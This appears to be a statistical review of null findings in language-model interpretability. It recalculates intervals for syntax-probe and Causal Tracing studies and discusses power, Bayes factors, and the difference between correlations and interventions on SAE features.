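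The main worry about this result is that the 190 reports may not be independent. They come from only 24 benchmark questions, each run with two random seeds and two versions of the intervention's timing. The model's decoding was deterministic, so repeated sham trials on one question may be near copies. If the reports carried only as much information as a quarter as many independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80 and barely exclude chance, if at all. An analysis that kept the pairs together could recover some of the lost precision. Ferrara also picked this result as the largest of eight without correcting for the choice, but this matters less because the interval implies a p-value of about 0.0001, which would still be significant after multiplying by eight.

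The evidence for the signal in Qwen's confidence is therefore suggestive, and the 7,570 Qwen pairs in the larger set would allow a much better test. Even the possibility of this signal limits what the tight bound can support. The bound applies to the words "yes" and "no", and it would be just as tight if the model had information about the change but never used it to choose between those words as it would be if the model had no information.

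## Two published null findings, recalculated

Most null findings are reported without an equivalence test or a Bayes factor, but readers can often calculate a confidence interval from the sample size and the published regression statistics. Two interpretability studies show how much that interval can change a conclusion. One compares 32 models, and the other compares 652 facts in a single model.

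### Syntax probes and grammar in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether syntax-probe accuracy predicts BLiMP accuracy. They described each sentence as a tree in which each word links to another, its head. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", for example, "guests" links to "donate". A model that misses this link may rate "donates" as more likely, because it agrees with "waiter".

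They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover these trees:

- The structural probe projects the activations so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of true links it recovers, ignoring their direction.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same but can only rotate and rescale the activations, which makes it less prone to memorising its training trees.
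- The head-word probe predicts the head of each word, so the direction of a link counts.

The probe was trained on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For each model, a layer was chosen by its score on other Treebank sentences, and the probe was then applied to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

A fourth probe served as a control. It predicts how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. This task shouldn't require syntax. If performance on the control predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as performance on the syntax probes does, both may simply reflect the general quality of a model's activations.

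They regressed BLiMP accuracy on each syntax probe's score, first alone and then together with the control's score. They ran these regressions for BLiMP as a whole and for each of its 13 grammatical phenomena, applying Holm's correction to the 13 tests.

#### From adjusted R² to an interval

The paper reports adjusted R², which is R² with a deduction for the number of predictors. With one predictor and 32 models, the deduction is easy to reverse:

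R² = 1 − (1 − adjusted R²) × 30/31

For the structural probe, the adjusted R² of 0.049 gives an R² of 0.080 and an r of 0.28. With 32 observations, that r has a p-value of about 0.117, which matches the published value. The same steps work for the other probes. The control appears twice because it was trained separately on the layers chosen for the structural and head-word probes.

| Probe | Adjusted R² (published) | p-value (published) | r (recalculated) | 95% interval (recalculated) |
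|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Head-word | −0.033 | 0.998 | 0.00 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| Control, structural layers | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| Control, head-word layers | 0.117 | 0.031 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

With 32 models, the minimum detectable correlation is 0.48, and a true correlation of 0.3 would produce a significant result only about 38% of the time. Even the head-word probe's r, which is almost exactly zero, is compatible with a true correlation of 0.35 in either direction.

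Agarwal and colleagues describe the effects as minimal, which is fair for the slopes but less so for the correlations. The structural probe's slope is 0.133, so a model that scores 15 points higher on the probe, roughly the full range among these models, should score about 2 points higher on BLiMP. The recalculated 95% interval for that difference is −0.5 to 4.5 points. But the models' BLiMP accuracies only range from about 78% to 86%, so 4.5 points would be more than half of that range.

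The comparison with the control is also inconclusive. On the head-word layers, the control's correlation is significant and the syntax probe's is not, but their intervals overlap heavily. On the structural layers, the two correlations are almost the same.

#### Related models and noisy probes

These intervals treat the 32 models as independent, but the list includes five Llama models and four each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. Grouped by name, the models fall into 13 families. If both measures had an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within families, the 32 models would provide about as much information as 21 independent models, and the structural probe's interval would widen to −0.17 to 0.64. With an intraclass correlation of 0.7, they would be equivalent to about 15 independent models, and the interval would be −0.26 to 0.69.

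The models also differ in how they were scored. Twenty-one of them predict text from left to right. For the other 11, Agarwal and colleagues had to use a substitute for the probability of a sentence. If the substitute shifts BLiMP scores up or down, it could hide a correlation that exists within each type of model.

Measurement noise could also make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. Across the 32 models, the structural and head-word probes have a rank correlation of only 0.52 with each other, although both measure how well a model's activations encode the tree. If they are two equally noisy measures of the same quantity, their reliability is about 0.52. Correcting the structural probe's r for this noise raises it to 0.39, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.80. This is a rough estimate, since some of the disagreement between the probes may reflect real differences between the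 two tasks.

The data therefore support the conclusion that probe accuracy, as researchers currently measure it, is not a near-perfect guide to BLiMP accuracy. Even with the strongest assumption about families, a correlation of 0.9 is well outside the interval. But the data do not support the paper's statement that probing "does not at all predict targeted outcomes", because the structural probe's result easily fits a true correlation of 0.4, which would be useful to anyone choosing between models.

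#### The 13 phenomena

Correcting for 13 tests raises the minimum detectable correlation to about 0.60, so the tests on single phenomena can miss even strong relationships. The corrected p-values can also be misleading. For the head-word probe, they are 1.0 for 12 of the 13 phenomena. Agarwal and colleagues call this striking, but it would happen about 70% of the time if no correlations existed and the tests were independent. Holm's method multiplies the second-smallest p-value by 12 and caps the result at 1, and the corrected values for larger p-values can't be lower than that result. Twelve values of 1.0 therefore only require the second-smallest uncorrected p-value to be above 0.083.

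The recalculated correlations for the structural probe are more varied than "no relation" would suggest. Five of the 13 are beyond the single-test cut-off of 0.35, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average:

| Phenomenon | r (recalculated) | Corrected p-value (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement ("himself" must match its noun) | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| Binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to) | 0.45 | 0.106 |
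| Negative polarity (words like "ever") | 0.44 | 0.121 |
| S-selection (whether a noun suits its verb) | −0.39 | 0.242 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | −0.46 | 0.106 |

Some of these relationships may be real and partly cancel each other out in the overall score. However, all of them come from the same 32 models, so one chance pattern can appear several times. If the effective number of models were 15, the cut-off would be about 0.50 and only anaphor agreement would pass.

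Agarwal and colleagues doubt the anaphor result because the control, which should have nothing to do with syntax, also predicts one phenomenon, irregular forms (such as "forgotten" instead of "forgot"), with a recalculated correlation of 0.57. This is a reasonable general warning about isolated correlations, but the control doesn't explain the anaphor result. The control has no significant correlation with anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression barely changes the structural probe's slope (0.165 before, 0.168 after, with a corrected p of 0.040). Irregular forms also depend heavily on knowledge of individual words, so a probe for word similarity might predict them for good reason.

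In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the anaphor result might come from multiple testing. In the published version, they suggest that accuracy is close to its ceiling. The orthogonal probe's correlation, recalculated as 0.62, would remain significant after correcting for all 39 tests across the three syntax probes. The shared families are a better reason for doubt, because with an effective sample of 15, neither probe's correlation would remain significant after correcting for 13 phenomena.

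The most informative null result is for subject-verb agreement, where a relationship seemed especially likely. The structural probe's recalculated correlation is −0.20, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.16. Widening the interval to account for the 13 phenomena tested raises its upper end to 0.32. If the models were independent, even the wider interval would rule out a strong positive correlation.

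#### Evidence from sentences

Two further analyses compare sentences within each model, so they aren't limited to 32 observations. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of sentence pairs and checked whether the probe recovered the link that decides the answer, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. After they removed unsuitable pairs, each set had 236 to 972 pairs. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched for about 40% to 60% of sentences in most models.

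The match rate expected by chance depends on how often the probe and the model are each correct, so a rate near 50% does not necessarily indicate chance. If the probe recovers the link in half of the sentences and the model is right on 70% of them, the match rate would be 50% with unrelated outcomes and 59% with a correlation of 0.2. The published range is therefore evidence against a strong relationship but not a weak one.

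The other analysis covers all 67 sets in BLiMP. For each model and set, a one-sided test compared the probe's scores on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. Only 8 sets showed a significant difference in the expected direction for at least five models. If the 1,000 pairs in each set were independent, these tests could detect correlations of about 0.12 to 0.15, depending on how many tests the correction covered. This is much better evidence against a strong relationship than the 32-point regression, although sentences built from one template vary little in structure and are not fully independent.

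In the same analysis, at least one model had a significant result in 26 of the 67 sets. If the correction covered the 32 models in each set, chance would produce about three such sets. Similarity between sentences may have made the p-values too small, but the result still looks more like a weak, inconsistent relationship than none.

### Causal Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether Causal Tracing shows where to edit a fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer. They mainly studied GPT-J, a small model by current standards, but researchers who edit facts in language models still cite the study. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because tracing had shown large average effects in the early-to-middle layers.

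Both measures are fractions of the largest change possible:

tracing effect = (true answer's probability regained by restoring the activations) / (probability lost to the noise)

rewrite score = (rise in the false answer's probability) / (largest possible rise)

For tracing, they restored five neighbouring layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect.

At layer 6, the correlation across the 652 facts was −0.13 (p < 0.001). The recalculated 95% interval runs from −0.20 to −0.05, which excludes any positive correlation. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. A correlation of zero from 652 facts has an interval of about ±0.08, much narrower than the interval from the 32 models.

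#### An edit score near its ceiling

The average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%, partly because Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods to stay at or just below that level. With the average so close to the maximum, the correlation may depend on very few facts. In the most extreme case, 1% of edits would fail completely and the rest would succeed completely. The correlation would then depend on how much the tracing effects of six or seven failed facts differed from the rest, and an r of −0.13 would mean that they averaged 1.3 standard deviations higher.

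The real scores are less extreme, but they seem to include a few large failures. When the regression predicts the rewrite score from the layer alone, the mean absolute error is 0.02 and the root-mean-square error is 0.073. If the errors were normally distributed, the root-mean-square error would be only about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Fisher's interval may therefore be too narrow.

A ceiling usually pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing its sign, so it can't easily explain the negative correlation. But it makes the near-zero correlations at other layers less informative, because average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried the original unscaled versions of both measures at layer 6 and found r = −0.006, with a recalculated interval of −0.08 to 0.07. The ceiling affects this check too, since the false answer's probability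 after the edit is close to 1 for nearly every fact.

#### What the 94.7% measures

The study's best-known comparison pools all the edited layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Most of the variance comes from a single layer, so the small increase is weak evidence that tracing is almost useless.

The published regression errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 for rewrite scores across all facts and layers. If scores averaged 98% at eight layers and zero at the last, that difference alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.31. Edits at the last layer must therefore fail almost every time. The 94.7% mainly reflects how poorly editing works at the last layer, and is little help in choosing among the other eight.

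A fairer measure is the share of variance the tracing effect explains, out of the variance that the choice of layer leaves unexplained. The square root of that share gives the typical size of the correlation within a layer, without its sign.

| Editing problem, score and method | Explained by layer | Points added by tracing | Share of the remainder (recalculated) | Typical size of r within a layer (recalculated) |
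|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact, rewrite score, ROME | 94.7% | 0.1 | 2% | 0.14 |
| False fact, paraphrase score, ROME | 27.9% | 2.4 | 3% | 0.18 |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite score, ROME | 42.2% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite score, fine-tuning one layer | 69.7% | 2.7 | 9% | 0.30 |

The first row is uncertain because the published 0.1 is rounded. Correlations between 0.10 and 0.17 would be consistent with it.

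The paraphrase score, which measures whether an edit also works when the prompt is worded differently, is the most useful check because it isn't as close to its ceiling. Tracing adds more information about this score than about the rewrite score, so tracing and edit success are not completely unrelated. But the relationship may be negative, meaning that facts with strong tracing effects at a layer are slightly harder to edit there. An overall score that averages rewriting, paraphrasing and leaving similar facts unchanged had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

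#### Fact Forcing and other checks

Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried restoring the output that the noise had produced, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and Fact Forcing. In Fact Forcing, the edit must make the model give the true answer even though noise has corrupted the subject of the prompt, so the task has the same noisy input and target as tracing.

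Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by ordinary training, was the only case with a clearly positive relationship. Tracing added about 3 percentage points to the explained variance, which Hase and colleagues consider weak. The recalculated correlation within layers is about 0.30, which is not negligible. This result is still not much help with real edits, because they don't require a model to answer correctly when its input is full of noise.

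Their main result held in most other checks:

- They used ZSRE, another dataset of facts, and GPT2-XL, an older model.
- They replaced tracing with a method that sets activations to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears.
- They restored ten layers at a time instead of five, and measured the effect only at the subject's last token.
- They kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

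These checks make it unlikely that one arbitrary choice produced the null, but they are not equally strong. The check with 74 facts has a minimum detectable correlation of 0.32 at a single layer. Most of the others still use the rewrite score, so they share its ceiling.

### Later work on tracing and editing

A correlation may be weak because tracing is unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different prompts, and the method pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but they suggest that a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 depends partly on the prompt's wording.

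Other studies compare averages across layers instead of individual facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both worked best in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The two ranges of layers overlapped but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring edit success directly. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because tracing can identify the right region on average and still fail to predict which facts will be easy to edit there.

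Two studies of multimodal models are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. But it compared only a few configurations, so the comparison is imprecise even though each result is averaged over many facts. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of those gains were less than half a point, such as 95.2% against 94.8% for successful edits. The last three layers also worked well in this study, so the failure of last-layer edits in GPT-J may not apply to other editing methods.

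Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They used probes to find 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that seemed to encode truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads worked far better than simple edits to random heads. When they optimised the edits, editing random heads often worked just as well.

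They then optimised edits to 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of the edits worked as well as training the whole model. None of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The recalculated 95% interval for the share of heads where an edit works this well is 7% to 42%, so the model probably has dozens or hundreds of them. This fits a suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is only weak evidence about location.

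### What each study excludes and which data would help

| | Syntax probes | Causal Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | 32 models | 652 facts, mostly in one model |
| Main correlation | 0.28 | −0.13 at layer 6 |
| 95% interval (recalculated) | −0.07 to 0.57 | −0.20 to −0.05 |
| Excluded | A near-perfect relationship | A positive relationship at layer 6 |
| Still possible | A moderate positive relationship | A relationship hidden by the ceiling at other layers, or present in other models |

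Testing the 32 models on more sentences would hardly improve the comparison. Each model already has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the sampling error in its BLiMP accuracy would be only about 0.15 points if the pairs were independent. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 independent models. Showing that the correlation lies within ±0.3 would take about 92, even if the true correlation were exactly zero.

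A wider range of models would be easier to get. If adding weaker or partly trained models doubled the spread in the two measures along the same straight line, a correlation of 0.28 would rise to about 0.50, which is large enough to detect with 32 independent models. The result would apply to that wider group, but not necessarily to the models people would choose between. For the sentence-level tests, publishing a correlation and interval for each set would show whether the non-significant results rule out weak relationships or just fail to find them.

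The editing study has enough facts. Hase and colleagues used about a tenth of their dataset, and using all of it would narrow the interval from about ±0.08 to ±0.02, but the rewrite scores would still be just as close to their ceiling. Weaker edits that succeed about half the time would make the scores vary more, so a correlation would be easier to detect. Tracing each fact with several wordings would show how noisy the tracing measure is, and repeating the study on newer models would show whether the result is specific to GPT-J.

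## What a null correlation says about an interpretability hypothesis

A confidence interval or an equivalence test limits the correlation between two measurements. The researcher with the doubt feature wanted to know something else, namely whether the feature tracks the model's doubt. Getting from a limit on ρ to a verdict on that hypothesis takes an argument with four premises:

1. If the hypothesis is true, the two measures have a correlation of at least ρ* in this population.
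2. The measures capture what the hypothesis is about.
3. The study would probably have detected a correlation of ρ*.
4. The study found no such correlation.

If all four premises hold, the null result weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because an unlucky sample can hide a real correlation. A larger sample strengthens only premises 3 and 4.

### When a real mechanism leaves little correlation

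Many hypotheses do not specify a ρ*, and even a hypothesis about a strong mechanism may predict a weak correlation. If "this feature tracks doubt" would still count as true at ρ = 0.02, a study would need about 20,000 independent prompts to have a good chance of detecting the correlation, and a null result from 400 prompts would be almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

Redundancy can produce a null correlation even when a feature causes the hypothesized behavior. Suppose a feature that makes a model hedge is active on half the prompts, and the model hedges on 50% of those. If the model hedged on only 20% of the other prompts, the correlation between the feature and hedging would be 0.31. But if a second feature causes hedging when the first is inactive, so that the model hedges on 44% of those prompts, the correlation is only 0.06.

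Different effects can also cancel. Suppose the doubt feature leads the model to check its work, which prevents errors, but is most active on hard questions, where errors are common. Let the correlation between the feature and difficulty be 0.6. Let error rise by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difficulty, and fall by 0.24 for each standard deviation of the feature at a fixed difficulty. Then:

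ρ = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.06

This is the correlation the researcher observed, and it would come from a feature with a substantial effect on errors.

The mechanism may also operate only in rare contexts. A feature active on very few prompts can correlate only weakly with a common behaviour, even if it reliably produces that behaviour when active.

These possibilities are a serious objection to premise 1, but a researcher can often test them. In the example with difficulty, the correlation among equally hard questions would be −0.21, which a test on 400 independent prompts would nearly always detect. To check for a backup feature, the researcher can look for prompts on which the backup is inactive. If the feature is rare, the researcher can collect prompts that activate it.

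Researchers who propose a hypothesis should say before testing it how likely complications such as redundancy are. Bringing up redundancy only after a null result makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Allowing for it in advance makes a near-zero correlation more probable under the hypothesis, so a strong correlation supports the hypothesis less.

### Wrong measures and undetectable effects

A defender of the hypothesis can also attribute the null result to poor measures. The error score may be a poor measure of doubt, and the feature's mean activation may hide what happens at a single token. The researcher can check this objection with a positive control, provided the control tests those same measures.

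Reblitz-Richardson reports a null finding and an apparent rebuttal that both had measurement problems. An early result seemed to show that harmfulness plays no causal role inside models that refuse harmful requests. Pushing activations along a "harmfulness" direction then switched 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies between complying and refusing, which seemed to refute this. A later control compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the most disruptive random directions switched most of them. Neither of the earlier results was good evidence about harmfulness in that model.

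Passing a positive control doesn't establish premise 3. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) studied audio and physiological data. Its controls passed for individual participants, but the effect of interest did not appear. Only a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper calls such a finding "a negative result about nothing at all". It recommends calculating power from the variation in the actual measurements, because using a nominal effect size can make the estimated number of trials wrong by a factor of ten.

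Premise 4 requires a non-significant result and an interval that excludes ρ*. In the running example, the interval excludes 0.20 if the 400 prompts are independent, but not if they are paraphrases of 40 templates.

### How much support the hypothesis loses

Suppose a reader knows only that a test at α = 0.05 was not significant. This happens 95% of the time if ρ is zero. If ρ equals ρ*, it happens when the study misses the correlation, which has a probability of one minus the power. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the verdict favours zero:

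support for zero over ρ* = 0.95 / (1 − power)

If a test at the 5% significance level has 80% power to detect a correlation of ρ*, a null result is 4.75 times as likely when ρ = 0 as when ρ = ρ* (0.95/0.20). This ratio is 19 at 95% power and 1.9 at 50% power. If ρ = 0 and ρ = ρ* were considered equally likely beforehand, ρ* still has a probability of about 17% after a null result at 80% power.

These ratios treat all non-significant results alike, which can be badly misleading. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) describes a hypothetical drug trial with 48 adverse events among 1,000 treated patients and 32 among 1,000 on placebo. The difference is not significant (p = 0.07), and the trial had about 87% power to detect a doubling of the risk. The observed risk ratio is 1.5, and the full data favour a doubling over no effect by 2.3 to 1, whereas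 the formula would give 7.4 to 1 in favour of no effect.

A study with low power can also provide strong evidence against a particular alternative. With 30 prompts, power is only 36% at ρ = 0.30, but if the observed correlation is r = −0.30, the data favour ρ = 0 over ρ = 0.30 by about 48 to 1. Greenland recommends that researchers interested in a particular alternative report its p-value instead of the power.

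#### The doubt feature

When r is known, the support for zero is the ratio of how probable that r is under the two hypotheses. This is a Bayes factor whose rival hypothesis names a single value. Suppose the doubt hypothesis predicts ρ* = 0.20, the 400 prompts are independent and the measures are free of noise:

1. On Fisher's scale, r = 0.06 becomes 0.0601 and ρ* = 0.20 becomes 0.2027. The standard error is 1/√397, or 0.0502.
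2. The result is therefore 1.197 standard errors above zero and 2.843 below the prediction.
3. The height of a normal curve at a distance of d standard errors is proportional to exp(−d²/2). The ratio of the two heights is exp[(2.843² − 1.197²)/2] = exp(3.32), or about 28.

So the observed r = 0.06 is 28 times as likely if the true correlation is zero as it is if the true correlation is 0.20. A prediction of "at least 0.20" fits the data no better, because larger true correlations make r = 0.06 even less likely.

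Now suppose that the prompts come from 40 templates, with an effective sample size of 123, and that the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Measurement noise lowers the expected r from 0.20 to 0.13, and the standard error rises to 1/√120, or 0.0913. The result is now 0.658 standard errors above zero and 0.770 below the prediction. The ratio is exp[(0.770² − 0.658²)/2], or about 1.1, so the study barely distinguishes the two hypotheses.

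| Prompts | Measures | Expected r if ρ* = 0.20 | p-value for that prediction | Support for zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Noise-free | 0.20 | 0.004 | 28 to 1 |
| From 40 templates | Noise-free | 0.20 | 0.12 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Independent | Noisy | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.3 to 1 |
| From 40 templates | Noisy | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.1 to 1 |

Noise alone removes nearly all the support, because an r of 0.06 is almost halfway between zero and 0.13. The ordinary p-value would not show this, because for independent prompts it is 0.23 whether or not the measures are noisy.

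The choice of ρ* matters just as much. With independent prompts and noise-free measures, r = 0.06 slightly favours a hypothesis that predicts a true correlation of 0.10 over one that predicts zero, by about 1.5 to 1. The same data count heavily against a hypothesis that predicts 0.20.

#### A limit that more data cannot remove

The 28 to 1 takes premises 1 and 2 for granted. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that the hypothesis, if true, produces a measured correlation of 0.20. Otherwise a backup feature, a cancelling effect or a bad measure leaves the correlation at zero. The support for "the hypothesis is false and ρ is zero" over "the hypothesis is true" is then:

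support = 1 / [(1 − q) + q/28]

With q = 0.9, the support falls from 28 to 7.6. It is 3.1 with q = 0.7 and 1.9 with q = 0.5. More prompts can shrink only the term q/28, so the support can never exceed 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9 and 3.3 for q = 0.7. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that a true hypothesis would leave no correlation can't get strong evidence against the hypothesis from this design, even with a million prompts. Finding a better measure or a population without the complication would help more than adding prompts.

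The values of q are judgments, and few researchers could defend a precise one. But they need only a rough value to tell whether the sample or the hypothesis limits the conclusion.

### Four claims that a null correlation may seem to refute

"The feature has nothing to do with doubt" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain no information about error | Failure of many kinds of predictor, including nonlinear ones, with ample data |
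| The information is not linearly readable | Failure of a linear probe on all the activations, with ample data |
| The model does not use the feature | Interventions that change the feature and measure the model's answers |
| The feature is useless for monitoring | The correlation, in the population that needs monitoring |

A null correlation between one feature and an outcome is very weak evidence that the model's internals lack information about that outcome. Suppose two features are each active on half the prompts, independently of each other, and the model makes an error exactly when only one of them is active. Together the two features determine every error, but each has zero correlation with error on its own. Any weighted sum of the two also has zero correlation with error, so a linear probe on them would fail too.

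Information can also be linearly readable when no single feature correlates noticeably with it, for example when it is spread across many weak features that a screen can miss.

A correlation bears most directly on the claim that a feature can be used to monitor for errors. A monitor only has to predict errors, so it doesn't matter whether the feature causes them. The monitor would have to use the feature's activation as it is, including any noise, so the researcher should correct r only for mistakes in the error score. With a reliability of 0.7 for the score and 400 independent prompts, the corrected interval runs from −0.05 to 0.19. Whether that makes the feature useless on its own depends on the margin chosen for the monitor, and the feature might still help in combination with other signals.

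#### Readable and used

Experiments show a difference between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under instructions to answer incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with a probe that reads truth from the activations, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

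They then ablated groups of features, removing their contribution from the activations. Ablating features near the top of both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features were ablated. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

Part of this gap was to be expected, because they had picked the shared features for their estimated influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller on statements they had not used for the rankings, at 12% against 8.5%. The introduction goes too far when it says the probe-only features do not change behaviour, since they changed several times as many answers as random features did. The experiment still shows that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model.

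### Correlation and intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) formalize this problem in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers usually pick SAE features from observations, such as correlations, and then use them in interventions, such as ablation or steering. The paper proves that, in general, the observations do not determine what the intervention will do.

The proof works by building a second model that matches every observation but responds differently to the intervention. A case with two prompts is enough to see how:

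1. Let the activations on the two prompts be x₁ and x₂, and let F be the function that turns activations into the model's output.
2. Pick a direction v at right angles to the difference between x₁ and x₂. The prompts do not differ at all along v.
3. Define a new function, F(x) + t × v·(x − x₁), where t is any number. The added term is zero on both prompts, so the outputs are unchanged. Every correlation, probe or other score calculated from these activations and outputs is unchanged too.
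4. Now steer the model by adding ε × v to its activations. The new function's output changes by ε × t more than the original's. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The same construction works for any number of prompts, as long as the intervention's average change includes a direction along which the prompts' activations do not vary. Guo and colleagues compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can differ along at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical steering change was in directions their data did not cover. The proof would no longer apply with enough varied prompts to cover every direction. It also treats the function as unknown, but someone who has the model's weights can calculate how the function responds.

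#### Why predictions from correlations go wrong

Observations can mislead even when the data cover the relevant directions. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a network stores the same quantity twice, but its output depends only on the second copy. The first copy correlates perfectly with the output, and a probe on it predicts that raising that copy by one unit will raise the output by one unit. But intervening on the first copy alone does not change the output.

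They prove that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the intervention's first-order effect (its effect for very small changes) always splits into three parts:

- The slope across prompts can differ from the model's average local sensitivity, because the response is curved.
- The activations that normally change along with the feature can differ from those that the intervention changes, as with the two copies.
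- The size of the intervention can vary from prompt to prompt together with the model's sensitivity to it. This matters for ablation, which changes more when the feature is more active.

They used gradients to estimate the effect itself. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for a prompt.

The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a probe were correct in only 17% to 35% of cases.

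The probe's figures look worse than chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token before the answer, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there. Another table in the paper gives a fairer idea of its accuracy by comparing the two predictions for each combination of feature and task. Both predictions were large enough to count in 331 combinations, and their signs agreed in 217 of these, or 66% (recalculated). That is better than chance, but still a poor basis for deciding which way a feature pushes the answer.

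The predictions of zero also show how a null correlation can miss a real effect. Of 548 combinations with a non-negligible gradient estimate for ablation, 213 involved a feature that was never active at the last token. A researcher who recorded activations only at that token would find no relationship between those features and anything else. Averaging over all tokens in the prompt mostly fixed this problem, but the averaged probes still overestimated the size of the effects and often predicted the wrong sign.

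Gradients were very accurate for small steering changes but often inaccurate for large ones. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size in about 65% to 74% of cases for features chosen by a standard discovery method. The experiments also cover only one layer in each of four models that are small or old by current standards. The size of the gap may differ in other models, although the proofs do not depend on the choice of model.

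#### Why neither null can replace the other

A null correlation for the doubt feature therefore doesn't show that ablating it would leave the model's answers unchanged. In the example with difficulty, ρ was only 0.06, but suppressing the feature would have caused more errors because the model would have stopped checking its work. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researcher has to intervene on it, or at least calculate gradients.

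Finding that an intervention has no effect doesn't show that the correlation is zero, either. In Guo and colleagues' example, ablating the unused copy has no effect, but you could still monitor the output perfectly by reading that copy.

An intervention with no effect is also weaker evidence that a feature is unused than it may seem. Méloux and colleagues describe a "hydra effect", in which ablating a component that matters leaves the behaviour unchanged because other components perform the same function. The effects of features ablated together can also cancel out. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more than about 96 of the shared features, fewer answers changed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

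The result can also depend on the type of intervention. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features in small Pythia models. In the setups where its positive controls worked, ablation had the expected effect for 40% of the features of interest. A second test, which activated features where they are normally inactive, supported 65% of the features in that comparison, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A researcher who used only ablation could have dismissed features that the other test supported.

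The intervention can also come too late in the network. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on Llama, replacing activations to remove harmful content reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14, with intervals that excluded zero, but had almost no effect at layer 16. The paper's explanation is that the model's answer was already determined by then. A study that intervened only at layer 16 might have concluded that harmful content doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

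*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. Under that standard, a negative intervention result supports only "not established", because one intervention at one site and one strength leaves other pathways untested. This rule is right for the broad claim that a model does not use some information at all, but too strict for a narrower claim, such as that ablating the doubt feature at a given layer changes fewer than 2% of answers on a given set of questions. A precise enough null result can establish the narrower claim, just as an equivalence test can establish that a correlation lies within a stated margin.
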